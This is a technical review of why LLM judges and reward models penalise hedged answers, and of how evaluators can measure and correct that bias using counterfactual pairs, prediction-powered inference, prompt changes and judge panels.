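| Model-written paper and film descriptions | Little effect or a modest rise in preference | Usually a larger rise | Fair: same texts, but only six people for each |

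## Does training teach judges to prefer unhedged prose?

Training on human preferences probably teaches reward models to penalise hedges, and a reward model that favours certainty makes the chat models trained with it sound more certain. There is much less evidence that these chat models then give hedged answers lower scores when they act as judges. The usual explanation for judges' bias against hedging requires that human raters prefer unhedged answers, that a reward model learns this preference from their choices, and that reinforcement learning passes it to a chat model that an evaluator then uses as a judge.

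### What human raters chose

*Relying on the Unreliable* examines every step except the last. Its researchers counted hedges and confidence markers in four preference datasets used to train a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project.

| | Chosen texts | Rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Contain hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Contain confidence markers | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Raters disfavoured hedges but did not favour confidence markers, since both were slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than confident ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confident ones.

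These figures don't fit together very well. If plain texts beat confident ones by 9% and confident ones beat hedged ones by 8%, plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17%, not 9%. The texts were not counterfactual pairs, so other differences between them probably affect the results. One of the four datasets is also synthetic, so some of the choices may not be human. The data are therefore compatible with people mildly disliking hedging, but they can't establish that hedges caused the rejections.

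### How reward models score hedges

For questions such as "What is the capital of X?", the researchers then had OpenAssistant's reward model score only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". They compared its average scores with how often people in their trivia experiment relied on similar openings.

| | Plain | Confident | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 4.03 | 0.82 | −1.86 |
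| People relied on the answer | 86.3% | 89.4% | 9.5% |

People relied on plain and confident openings about equally, but the reward model scored the confident ones more than three points lower. It ranked plain openings first, confident ones second and hedged ones last, and EMBER's judges followed the same order when they chose between answers.

Reward scores also imply how often a rater should choose one text over another. Developers usually train a reward model $R$ to score the chosen text $y_c$ above the rejected text $y_r$ for the same prompt $x$, by minimising

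$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\big)\right],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If OpenAssistant used this method, applying $\sigma$ to the difference between two scores gives the predicted probability that a rater prefers the first text. For the average plain and hedged scores, that probability is $\sigma(5.89)\approx99.7\%$. In the preference data, plain texts won only about 54.5% of comparisons with hedged texts, if "9%" means percentage points.

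The two figures aren't comparable, so they don't establish extreme amplification. The hedge made up nearly the whole response in the reward test, but in the training data it could be one phrase in a long text.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones on complete answers to multiple-choice questions from four datasets. Each answer had a direct version ("The answer is...") and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". On every dataset, all five models preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge, except that AllenAI's model preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of trivia-style questions with plausible wrong answers.

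The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a direct wrong one, averaged over the four datasets. The figures for direct right answers are calculated from the reported penalties.

| Reward model | Right answer direct | Right answer hedged | Penalty (points) | Penalty after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
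| Skywork Qwen 8B | 76% | 53% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 75% | 52% | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 73% | 46% | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The average penalty is 22.6 percentage points. OpenAssistant's model had the smallest penalty, partly because it already performed no better than chance. It also marked down hedged wrong answers less than most of the newer models did, so the test with bare openings may have exaggerated its bias.

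The preference for direct answers hardly depended on whether the reward model could answer the question. On maths questions, Skywork's Llama model always scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version, even when it had ranked a wrong answer above the right one. A tiny but consistent penalty for hedging could produce this result. The 27-point loss of accuracy is better evidence that the penalty is large, because it means a hedge often outweighed correctness.

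Fein and colleagues did not show these answers to people. Raters who don't know the correct answer might also choose the direct version nearly every time, so it is unclear whether the reward models exaggerate the raters' preference or reproduce it.

Two of the models start from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, but different developers turned them into reward models. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI's model preferred hedged wrong answers 62.6% of the time and Skywork's only 8.3%. Shared pretraining can't easily explain such a large gap, which suggests that their later training matters.

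Results on length also show how much training data can change a reward model's preferences. The developers of the newer models curated their data to remove a preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected. AllenAI's model picked the right maths answer over a wrong one 81.2% of the time when the right one was concise and 56.2% when it was padded. For OpenAssistant's older model, the figures were 49.5% and 83.7%. Hou and colleagues suggest that a difference in training may explain why Skywork-Critic had no preference for longer answers while the other three judges did.

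### Removing the penalty from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also reduced the hedge penalty without retraining the reward models. Their method looks for a direction in the model's internal numbers that represents hedging, then removes it:

1. Write a direct and a hedged version of each answer, using at least 500 questions per dataset that are not part of the test.
2. Run both versions through the reward model and record its hidden state $\mathbf{h}$, the list of numbers it has computed at the last token just before it produces a score.
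3. Subtract the average state for direct answers from the average state for hedged ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives the hedging direction $\mathbf{p}$.
4. For each new answer, remove the part of the state that lies along this direction, and calculate the score from what remains:

$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{null}}=\mathbf{h}-(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{p}.$$

If the score is a weighted sum of the state, $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$, the correction subtracts $(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h})(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p})$ from it. Suppose $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{p}=-2$, and $\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$ is 2 for a hedged answer and 0.5 for the direct version. The hedging direction then contributes −4 to the hedged answer's score and −1 to the direct version's. The correction removes both contributions, and with them the three-point penalty for hedging.

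The correction nearly eliminated the average loss of accuracy for four of the models. For OpenAssistant's model, it turned a penalty for hedged answers into a small advantage. When a model could already identify the right answer, it still preferred the direct version in all 20 combinations of model and dataset, though less strongly. When it couldn't, it now preferred the hedged version in 18 of the 20. So the correction left some useful sensitivity to hedging, apparently because the models' response to hedges is not confined to one direction.

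The correction also left average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, unchanged at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues found 257 cases in the test where it changed which response a model preferred. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain, at 3.29 out of 10 compared with 2.40. This suggests that the direction captures hedging in ordinary text and not only the phrase used to find it.

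Fein and colleagues wanted reward models to rank direct right answers first, then hedged right answers, hedged wrong answers and direct wrong answers. This order is sensible for deciding which answers deserve trust, but readers who don't know the right answer can't follow it. A corrected model might therefore predict their trust less well than the original. The researchers did not train chat models with the corrected reward models, so their experiment doesn't test whether the bias passes from reward models to chat models.

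### What chat models learn from the reward

*Relying on the Unreliable* compares three versions of GPT-3 that were asked to answer questions and express their certainty. The base version, which had only been pretrained, and a version tuned on example responses both used more hedges than confidence markers. The third version, which had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), used more confidence markers than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal, but the comparison could not separate the effects of RLHF from those of earlier tuning.

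OpenAssistant's reward model was not used to train any of these systems, so the study shows that the biases are similar, but not that one caused the other. The comparison also covers what models write when asked to express certainty, which may differ from how they respond to hedges in someone else's writing.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, changed the reward itself. They first asked two models, before and after preference training, to rate their confidence in their own answers from 0 to 10. The ratings varied widely before training and clustered near the top afterwards. To find out why, they added random confidence scores, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to the responses in RewardBench, a set of paired better and worse responses.

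When two copies of the same response differed only in their confidence score, reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, whether the response was good or bad. When the worse of two responses had a high score and the better one a low score, the models chose the worse one much more often than they did without scores.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets generally lack such scores. So reward models are unlikely to have learned this preference directly from raters' choices between high and low numbers. The models may have generalised from raters' preference for text that sounds certain, or from the usual association between high scores and good things.

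The researchers tried two ways to stop reinforcement learning from rewarding confidence regardless of quality. Both modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ receives a high confidence score $h$ in one copy and a low score $l$ in another. With $\hat{x}$ as a prompt that asks for confidence, the new loss is

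$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRM}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(R(\hat{x},y_c,h)-R(\hat{x},y_c,l)\big)+\log\sigma\big(R(\hat{x},y_r,l)-R(\hat{x},y_r,h)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards high confidence on chosen responses, and the second rewards low confidence on rejected ones.

The second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output. It removes the confidence score from a response, calculates the reward $\hat{r}$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar{r}$ of recent rewards. With confidence $s$ rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the final reward is

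$$r=\hat{r}+2(\hat{r}-\bar{r})(s-0.5).$$

If the average reward is 1, a response with a reward of 3 has its reward adjusted to 4.6 when its stated confidence is 0.9 and to 1.8 when it is 0.2. A response with a reward of −1 has its reward adjusted to −2.6 at 0.9 confidence and to 0.2 at 0.2 confidence. High confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average. Neither method checks whether the answer is true, so both depend on the quality judgments of raters or the reward model.

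The table shows expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, for Llama 3 8B when it answered without written reasoning. In the fourth column, training used prompts that asked for confidence but kept the ordinary reward model.

| Dataset | Before RLHF | Ordinary PPO | Confidence prompts, ordinary reward | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.839 | 0.803 |
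| SciQ (science) | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.027 | 0.032 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.121 | 0.046 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.399 | 0.349 |
| Object counting | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.479 | 0.441 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.385 | 0.332 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but here it reduced calibration error on four of the six datasets. If a model nearly always reports high confidence, its calibration error falls whenever its accuracy rises, even if it gets no better at judging its own answers. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. The AUC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell on five of the six datasets.

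Comparing the fourth column with PPO-M is a better test of the reward model's influence, because the two used the same training prompts and differed only in the reward model. The retrained reward model gave a lower error on every dataset. With the ordinary one, the AUC was between 0.50 and 0.52, so the chat model's stated confidence was almost unrelated to whether its answers were right. The comparison is good evidence that bias in a reward model passes to the chat model, at least for numerical confidence. Stated confidence was not very informative under PPO-M either (AUC 0.49 to 0.61), so much of PPO-M's benefit probably came from lowering confidence overall.

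General response quality did not seem to decline. PPO-M scored 8.05 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 8.00 for ordinary PPO.

### From writing to judging

An LLM judge is a general chat model that follows an evaluator's instructions, not a reward model. Preference training rewards the chat model for the answers it writes, which usually don't include verdicts on other answers. A model could therefore learn to avoid hedges in its own writing and still score hedged answers fairly.

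Some chat models do contain something like a reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a chat model on human choices without a separate reward model, and its implicit reward for a text is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the trained model would write the text, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before this training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Leng and colleagues calculated this reward for Tulu 2, a chat model trained with DPO, and found that it also favoured high confidence scores. An evaluator could use the same model as a judge, so the preference is at least present in a network that can give verdicts. But the calculation measures how much training raised the probability of writing a text. The researchers did not ask the model which text was better, and its answer might have been different.

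Reward models and LLM judges share some biases. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that both chose vague answers more often than people did. Judges could have inherited such preferences from reward models, but the similarity could also come from similar pretraining.

The same trained judge can also show more or less bias depending on its settings. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 4B, a small model that can answer with or without reasoning first. When the researchers made answers wordier, its verdicts had an average consistency of 73.86 without reasoning and 83.48 with it. The study did not test hedging, and EMBER found that asking for reasoning can either increase or reduce the penalty for hedges.

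### Other possible sources of the preference

Pretraining could teach a model to associate hedges with poor answers before any rater is involved, because in ordinary writing, people who say "I'm not sure" may well be wrong more often. Base models tend to write more hedges than confidence markers, but they could still associate hedges with mistakes. The large difference between the two Llama-based reward models suggests that later training can weaken or strengthen any such association.

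Preference training need not be the source of a judge's bias, as evidence on self-preference shows. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared judges that had only been pretrained with judges that had further training, and measured how far they favoured their own answers beyond what quality justified. Both groups showed this bias, and further training did not make it worse. A preference for unhedged prose could be different, because raters' choices directly involve how an answer is worded but not whether it came from the model that later acts as judge.

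The judge's instructions could plausibly also lead it to penalize hedging. A rubric that rewards clear, direct or helpful answers gives a judge a legitimate reason to mark down a hedge, whatever its training. This probably contributes when judges score open-ended writing, but it explains EMBER's trivia results less well, because there the judge only had to mark whether an answer was correct. To measure how much of the penalty depends on instructions, researchers could run the same pairs with three rubrics: one that rewards directness, one that rewards appropriate caution and one that mentions neither.

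Judges may also prefer wording that resembles what chat models usually write. Fein and colleagues tested this in reward models, using 4,800 responses from 24 language models. They calculated how probable each response was under one model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. Rewards rose with resemblance to some models but fell with resemblance to others, so familiar wording is not always an advantage.

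If familiarity affects judges, it could explain their order of preference as well as direct learning from raters can. Chat models mostly write plain answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, answers to prompts that encouraged reasoning or expressions of certainty contained confidence markers 20% of the time and hedges 14% of the time. Plain answers should therefore seem most familiar to a judge and hedged ones least familiar, which matches the order of preference EMBER found. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing hedged and plain answers to which a judge assigns equal probability. If the judge still penalized hedging, unfamiliar wording could not be the whole cause.

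Even then, it would be hard to treat familiarity and preference training as entirely separate explanations. Preference training may be why chat models rarely hedge, in which case raters' choices affect the judge indirectly.

### Separating inheritance from amplification

A judge inherits a bias if preference training gives it a preference that raters already had. It amplifies the bias if the cue ends up affecting its judgments more than theirs. To tell these apart, researchers would need to test the same judge before and after preference training, and have people judge the same counterfactual pairs. Suppose a hedge lowers people's acceptance rate by five percentage points. The table shows four possible results for the judge.

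| People | Judge before training | Judge after training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | −5 | Training passed on the human preference |
| −5 | 0 | −20 | Training introduced the preference and amplified it |
| −5 | −20 | −20 | The penalty came from an earlier stage |
| −5 | −20 | −5 | Preference training brought the judge closer to people |

We need the "before" column to tell whether a judge learned a 20-point penalty for hedging during preference training or already had it, and the human column to tell whether a learned penalty is too large.

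A base model is a poor choice for the "before" test. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared base judges with instruction-tuned ones and found that, at the sizes tested, the base models could not apply a rubric at all. Any difference between the two therefore reflects both a new ability to judge and whatever preferences the training added. The same problem could affect the result in *Beyond the Surface*, since the verdicts of a judge that barely understands the task may be weak evidence of its preferences.

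A better starting point is a model tuned to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Leng and colleagues used such models, and their experiment could easily be extended. From the same starting point, they trained one version with an ordinary reward model and another with a reward model retrained to stop favouring high confidence. Prompting the starting model and both trained versions to judge hedged and unhedged answers would show whether the reward model's bias affects verdicts as well as writing. A difference between the two trained versions would be particularly informative, because both went through reinforcement learning.

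The human comparison also needs care. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) has human labels for the answers its judges compare, and uses them to measure whether judges favour answers from related models. For each judge, it calculates how much more often than people the judge prefers those answers, then subtracts the same excess for six unrelated judges. Most results are positive. But if every judge sees the same items, the human labels cancel out:

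$$(J-H)-(C-H)=J-C,$$

where $J$, $H$ and $C$ are the preference rates of the judge, people and the control judges. The result shows how far a judge differs from other judges. To measure amplification of a human bias, researchers would need to report $J-H$ itself.

Existing labels may not be enough for hedging either. For each bias it tests, including a preference for assertive answers, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) takes 500 pairs of answers with human preference labels and alters the wording. People labeled only the original answers, so the labels can't show how they would have reacted to the altered ones. The paper's definition of assertiveness bias also compares confident answers with hedged ones and leaves out plain ones. New human ratings would have to cover plain, confident and hedged versions of each answer.

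Those ratings should come from two groups. One should be raters who choose between answers under the conditions used to collect preference data, to show which preferences the judge could have learned. The other should be ordinary readers who rate how much they trust a single answer, to show whether the judge shares their bias. Both groups are needed because a judge could match the raters exactly and still predict readers' trust badly. Raters may dislike hedges because they make an answer less useful, while readers may trust a hedged answer less but still be glad of the warning.

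## How can an evaluator measure and correct the difference?

An evaluator can measure the difference by having readers and the judge rate the same counterfactual pairs, then comparing how much the cue shifts each set of ratings. The simplest correction is to adjust the judge's scores by that difference. Researchers have tested few of the other common remedies on credibility ratings.

### Auditing one cue

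An audit of a single cue, such as hedging, has five steps:

1. Decide whether the judge should predict readers' ratings or assess whether answers are correct. If it should predict ratings, decide which readers and which response matter, such as stated trust or willingness to follow advice.
2. Build counterfactual pairs that differ only in the cue.
3. Check that the claims are the same in both versions.
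4. Have readers and the judge rate both versions separately. No reader should see both versions of a text, and the judge should receive each one in a fresh prompt.
5. Estimate $\Delta_H$, $\Delta_J$ and the difference between them, with a margin of error for each.

Word lists help with the second step. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges such as "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a word such as "not" appears within the three words before it. An evaluator can search the plain version with this list to confirm that it contains no hedges. Reporting results for different hedges separately is also useful. When Liu and Cohan grouped similar phrases, they kept "probably" and "possibly" apart because the two express different levels of confidence.

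If the cue is an added phrase, a text comparison will show whether anything else changed. Rewrites need more careful checking. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) has a model restyle answers and gives it a checklist that includes whether two responses are identical apart from the answers they contain. For a credibility audit, people who don't know the hypothesis could also list the claims in each version.

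A small study can easily miss a real change in quality, so finding no significant difference is weak evidence that the versions are equivalent. *Inside the Unfair Judge* therefore used an equivalence test to check whether the data ruled out a change larger than a chosen margin of 0.30 points. According to the paper, some added notes could also be real evidence about quality, such as a statement that 87% of reviewers found an answer unhelpful.

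### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An evaluator has 200 answers, each in a plain and a hedged version, and four readers rate each version for credibility from 1 to 5. That makes 1,600 ratings. If individual ratings of the same version vary with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of $\Delta_H$ is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1/4+1/4}{200}}=0.05,$$

or somewhat more if hedges affect some answers more than others. Suppose hedging changes readers' ratings by −0.10 (standard error 0.05) and the judge's by −0.45 (standard error 0.04). If the errors in these estimates are independent, then

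$$\Delta_J-\Delta_H=-0.35,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{0.05^2+0.04^2}\approx0.064,$$

and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.48 to −0.22. The judge clearly penalises hedges more than readers do.

However, the errors are probably not independent, because readers and judge rated the same answers. A hedge may matter more in an answer about a drug dose than in one about a film, for both of them. If the sample happens to contain many answers of the first kind, both estimates will be too negative, and these errors will partly cancel when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. The solution is a paired analysis, which first calculates the difference for each answer,

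$$D_i=\left[J(x_i')-J(x_i)\right]-\left[H(x_i')-H(x_i)\right],$$

then takes the average of $D_i$ and bases the standard error on how much $D_i$ varies. The estimate is still −0.35. If the two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would fall to 0.046 and the interval would narrow to between −0.44 and −0.26. A negative correlation would widen it. When each reader rates many answers, the analysis also has to allow for the fact that one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

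The same principle applies when the judge gives verdicts instead of scores. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* added various cues to 4,504 cases and counted changes in both directions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdict changed from right to wrong in 384 cases and from wrong to right in 291. This imbalance was significant under McNemar's test, which uses only the cases that changed, although the net loss in accuracy was just 2 percentage points.

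The right correction depends on what the judge is used for. A judge used to predict readers' ratings needs 0.35 points added to its scores for hedged answers, which leaves the 0.10-point penalty that readers apply. A judge used to grade correctness needs 0.45 points added, provided the hedge gives no information about correctness beyond what the judge can already check. The second correction is much easier to estimate because it doesn't require readers' ratings.

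Either correction fixes only the average difference. Readers' reaction to a hedge can depend on whether the answer is right, so an evaluator may need separate corrections for right and wrong answers. It is also sensible to test a correction on new texts and to repeat the audit after changing the judge model or its prompt.

### Can the judge replace a human rater?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, offers a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators. It needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

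1. Leave out one person, $j$, and compare both that person's rating and the model's with the ratings from everyone else.
2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of items on which the model matches the others at least as well as person $j$ does, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which person $j$ matches them at least as well as the model does. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^f>\rho_j^h-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of the model, and the researchers set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts.
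4. Repeat this for each person and correct for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

On nine of the ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one kind of prompt. When rating the same summaries, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. A judge that passes on helpfulness would therefore still need a separate test on credibility.

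Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, tested newer ones, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, with a procedure that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. If $R_h$ is the agreement among three people and $R_m$ the agreement after the replacement, the model passes when the data show that

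$$R_m+0.1(1-R_h)>R_h.$$

A model passes if replacing one person with it raises disagreement by at most a tenth. When prompts asked for reasoning first, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. None passed on a dataset about persuasion, which is perhaps the closest of the 20 datasets to a test of credibility. Agreement among people on that dataset was 0.31, and replacing one person with a model reduced it to between 0.01 and 0.18.

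Both tests can miss a bias tied to a single cue. Suppose 5% of the answers are hedged, and a judge does as well as a given person on plain answers but worse on every hedged one. Then $\rho_j^h-\rho_j^f$ is only 0.05, within even the smallest allowance, and with enough items the judge would pass. Running the test on hedged answers alone would help reveal the bias. It would not reveal a penalty that the human raters share, a limitation that Omar and colleagues acknowledge in every test based on human ratings.

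### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, uses a small set of human ratings to correct a large set of judge scores. Suppose people and the judge both rate $n$ texts, and the judge alone rates another $N$. The estimate of the average human rating is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+N}J(x_j)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(x_i)-\lambda J(x_i)\right].$$

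The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. When $\lambda = 0$, the estimate is the human average. When $\lambda = 1$, it is the judge's average minus its average error on the texts that people also rated, which is the version in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, however biased the judge is. This holds only if the human-rated texts are a random sample.

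PPI can estimate a cue effect if the evaluator replaces each rating in the formula with the change in rating between a text's two versions. Suppose the judge in the invented example also rated 800 more pairs, and its ratings changed by an average of −0.41. With $\lambda=1$, the new estimate of readers' reaction is $-0.41+[-0.10-(-0.45)]=-0.06$.

How much this improves on human ratings alone depends on how closely the judge follows them. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives the effective number of human ratings as

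$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1-r^2\left(1-n/T\right)},$$

where $T$ is the total number of texts and $r$ the correlation between judge and people. With 50 human-rated texts out of 1,000, a judge with the correlation of 0.804 found in *Judge's Verdict* makes them worth about 130. A judge with the correlation of 0.222 found in *Beyond Belief* makes them worth about 52, so for credibility, it may hardly be worth using a judge. Arawjo recommends an $r^2$ of at least 0.4 and at least 30 human ratings for each condition.

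PPI can also leave a cue bias in place when the evaluator corrects several groups together. Suppose one chatbot hedges 40% of its answers and another hedges none, and the judge's excess penalty is 0.35 points per hedged answer. The judge will underrate the first chatbot by an average of 0.14 points relative to the second. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change this gap, so each chatbot needs its own sample of human ratings. If both chatbots answered the same questions, Arawjo advises using the same questions in both samples.

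In a simulation, Arawjo compared two prompts for a system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. The better prompt produced shorter feedback, which put it at a disadvantage because the judge favoured length. The judge's raw scores showed almost no difference between the prompts (−0.08 points out of 25), despite its high agreement with people (0.83). Correcting the scores with human ratings of 15 items per prompt put the shorter feedback ahead by 1.43 points, close to the true difference of 1.5. Arawjo also warns against just subtracting the judge's average error and then treating the adjusted scores as human ratings, because this ignores the uncertainty in the correction and makes the result look more precise than it is.

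Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects an average, but it doesn't correct the scores of individual texts or identify which cue caused the error. If the judge's job is to grade correctness, the human labels have to come from people who can check the facts.

### Which remedies work?

Other remedies change what the judge receives or how it works. Which ones are suitable depends on the judge's job.

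| Remedy | To predict readers | To grade correctness | Direct evidence from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide source labels | Unsuitable if readers see them | Suitable | No test found as a remedy, but it should work by design |
| Remove hedges | Unsuitable if readers see them | Suitable, unless uncertainty is being graded | No test found |
| Change the prompt | Should bring the cue effect close to readers' | Should bring the cue effect close to zero | Tests on tone and formatting, with mixed results |
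| Use several judges | Helps if their biases differ | Helps if their biases differ | Tests on other biases, with limited gains |
| Ask for readers' ratings | Suitable | Unsuitable | No comparison with the judge's own ratings found |

#### Hiding labels and removing hedges

A judge can't react to a label it doesn't receive, though it may still infer the author from the style. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) studies how a text's earlier scores affect judges. It calls removing such information the direct way to avoid exposure, but tests only changes to the prompt. To predict how readers who see a label would rate a text, an evaluator could hide the label from the judge, then add the label's measured effect on people to the judge's score.

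No published study seems to have tested removing hedges before an LLM judge grades an answer. The closest evidence concerns judges' preference for their own answers. When *Beyond the Surface* rewrote answers in a different style, its measure of this preference fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5 7B. Rewriting can therefore weaken a bias that depends on style, but it did not eliminate this one.

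Removing hedges can also destroy information that the evaluator wants to grade. Suppose two chatbots each get 70 of 100 questions right. One never hedges, while the other hedges 25 of its 30 wrong answers and 5 of its 70 right ones. The second chatbot's unhedged answers are right 93% of the time and its hedged ones only 17%, so its hedges help users judge which answers to trust. With the hedges removed, the two chatbots look equally good. Deleting a hedge can also make a true claim false, as when "this drug may cause headaches" becomes "this drug causes headaches".

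An evaluator who needs to grade both correctness and hedging could use two passes. In the first, the evaluator removes the hedges that only introduce the answer, and the judge marks whether the answer is correct. In the second, the evaluator restores the hedges and checks whether the chatbot hedged more often when it was wrong.

#### Changing the prompt

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026), which shares its title with the 2024 paper by Thakur and colleagues, is the most detailed test of prompts. It compared nine strategies on five judges, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. One measure was formatting bias, or how much more often a judge chose an answer with headings and lists than the same content in plain prose. Asking for step-by-step analysis reduced this bias from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini. No strategy consistently reduced judges' preferences about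 length.

Claude's results also show why an evaluator should measure cue effects directly. A prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step analysis, run with the answers in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with people from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's formatting bias rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would have judged this prompt the best for Claude.

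Two people judged 30 of the formatting pairs and chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average. Four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was already close to the human average at 53%. Telling GPT-4o to ignore formatting might therefore make it slightly worse at predicting readers' choices, although two people are too few to be sure what readers prefer.

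The evidence is mixed on whether prompting can limit the effect of confident wording on judges. In the experiment by Tapwal and colleagues, a prompt that made judges write down evidence first kept the effect of an assertive tone small. In EMBER, however, asking for reasoning sometimes increased the penalty for hedging. An evaluator can't assume that a prompt that reduces one bias will reduce another.

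#### Using several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges reduces the biases particular to each judge, but not a bias they share. If three judges have cue effects of −0.30, −0.45 and −0.60, their average score has a cue effect of −0.45. All five of EMBER's judges penalised hedges, so a panel of those judges would too.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of up to five judges on ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Bias fell as panels grew, but most of the gain came from adding the second judge. One reason for such diminishing returns is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The ten therefore carried about as much information as

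$$\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found even more overlap, and its best single judge did better than the whole panel.

Using judges from different model families may not help enough. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that this alone did not make the judges' errors independent when they all had the same prompt. It also found that stronger judges were less easily swayed by padding, although EMBER showed no such reliable pattern for hedges.

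Two judges with opposite biases could be more useful than one. *BayesJudge* (2026) simulated two weak judges, one favouring the first answer and the other the second. Together they gave better estimates of human raters' errors than any single judge did. But the method has to model the judges' biases, and it may be hard to find a judge that favours hedged answers.

Arawjo shows that a panel of LLM judges can mislead even a careful researcher. Six judges from different companies scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their average agreed reasonably well with trained raters (a weighted kappa of 0.66). The panel's scores differed significantly between topics ($p=0.00019$), while the raters' scores did not ($p=0.47$). After the panel's scores were corrected using 30 human-rated essays per topic, the false difference was no longer significant.

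#### Asking the judge to predict readers

An evaluator who wants readers' ratings could ask the judge to predict them, for example by asking how trustworthy a reader with no medical training would find an answer. No published test seems to compare this kind of prompt with one that asks for the judge's own rating of the same texts. Asking this way is not enough on its own, since the judge in *Beyond Belief* was asked how believable each text would feel to an average reader and still matched human ratings poorly.

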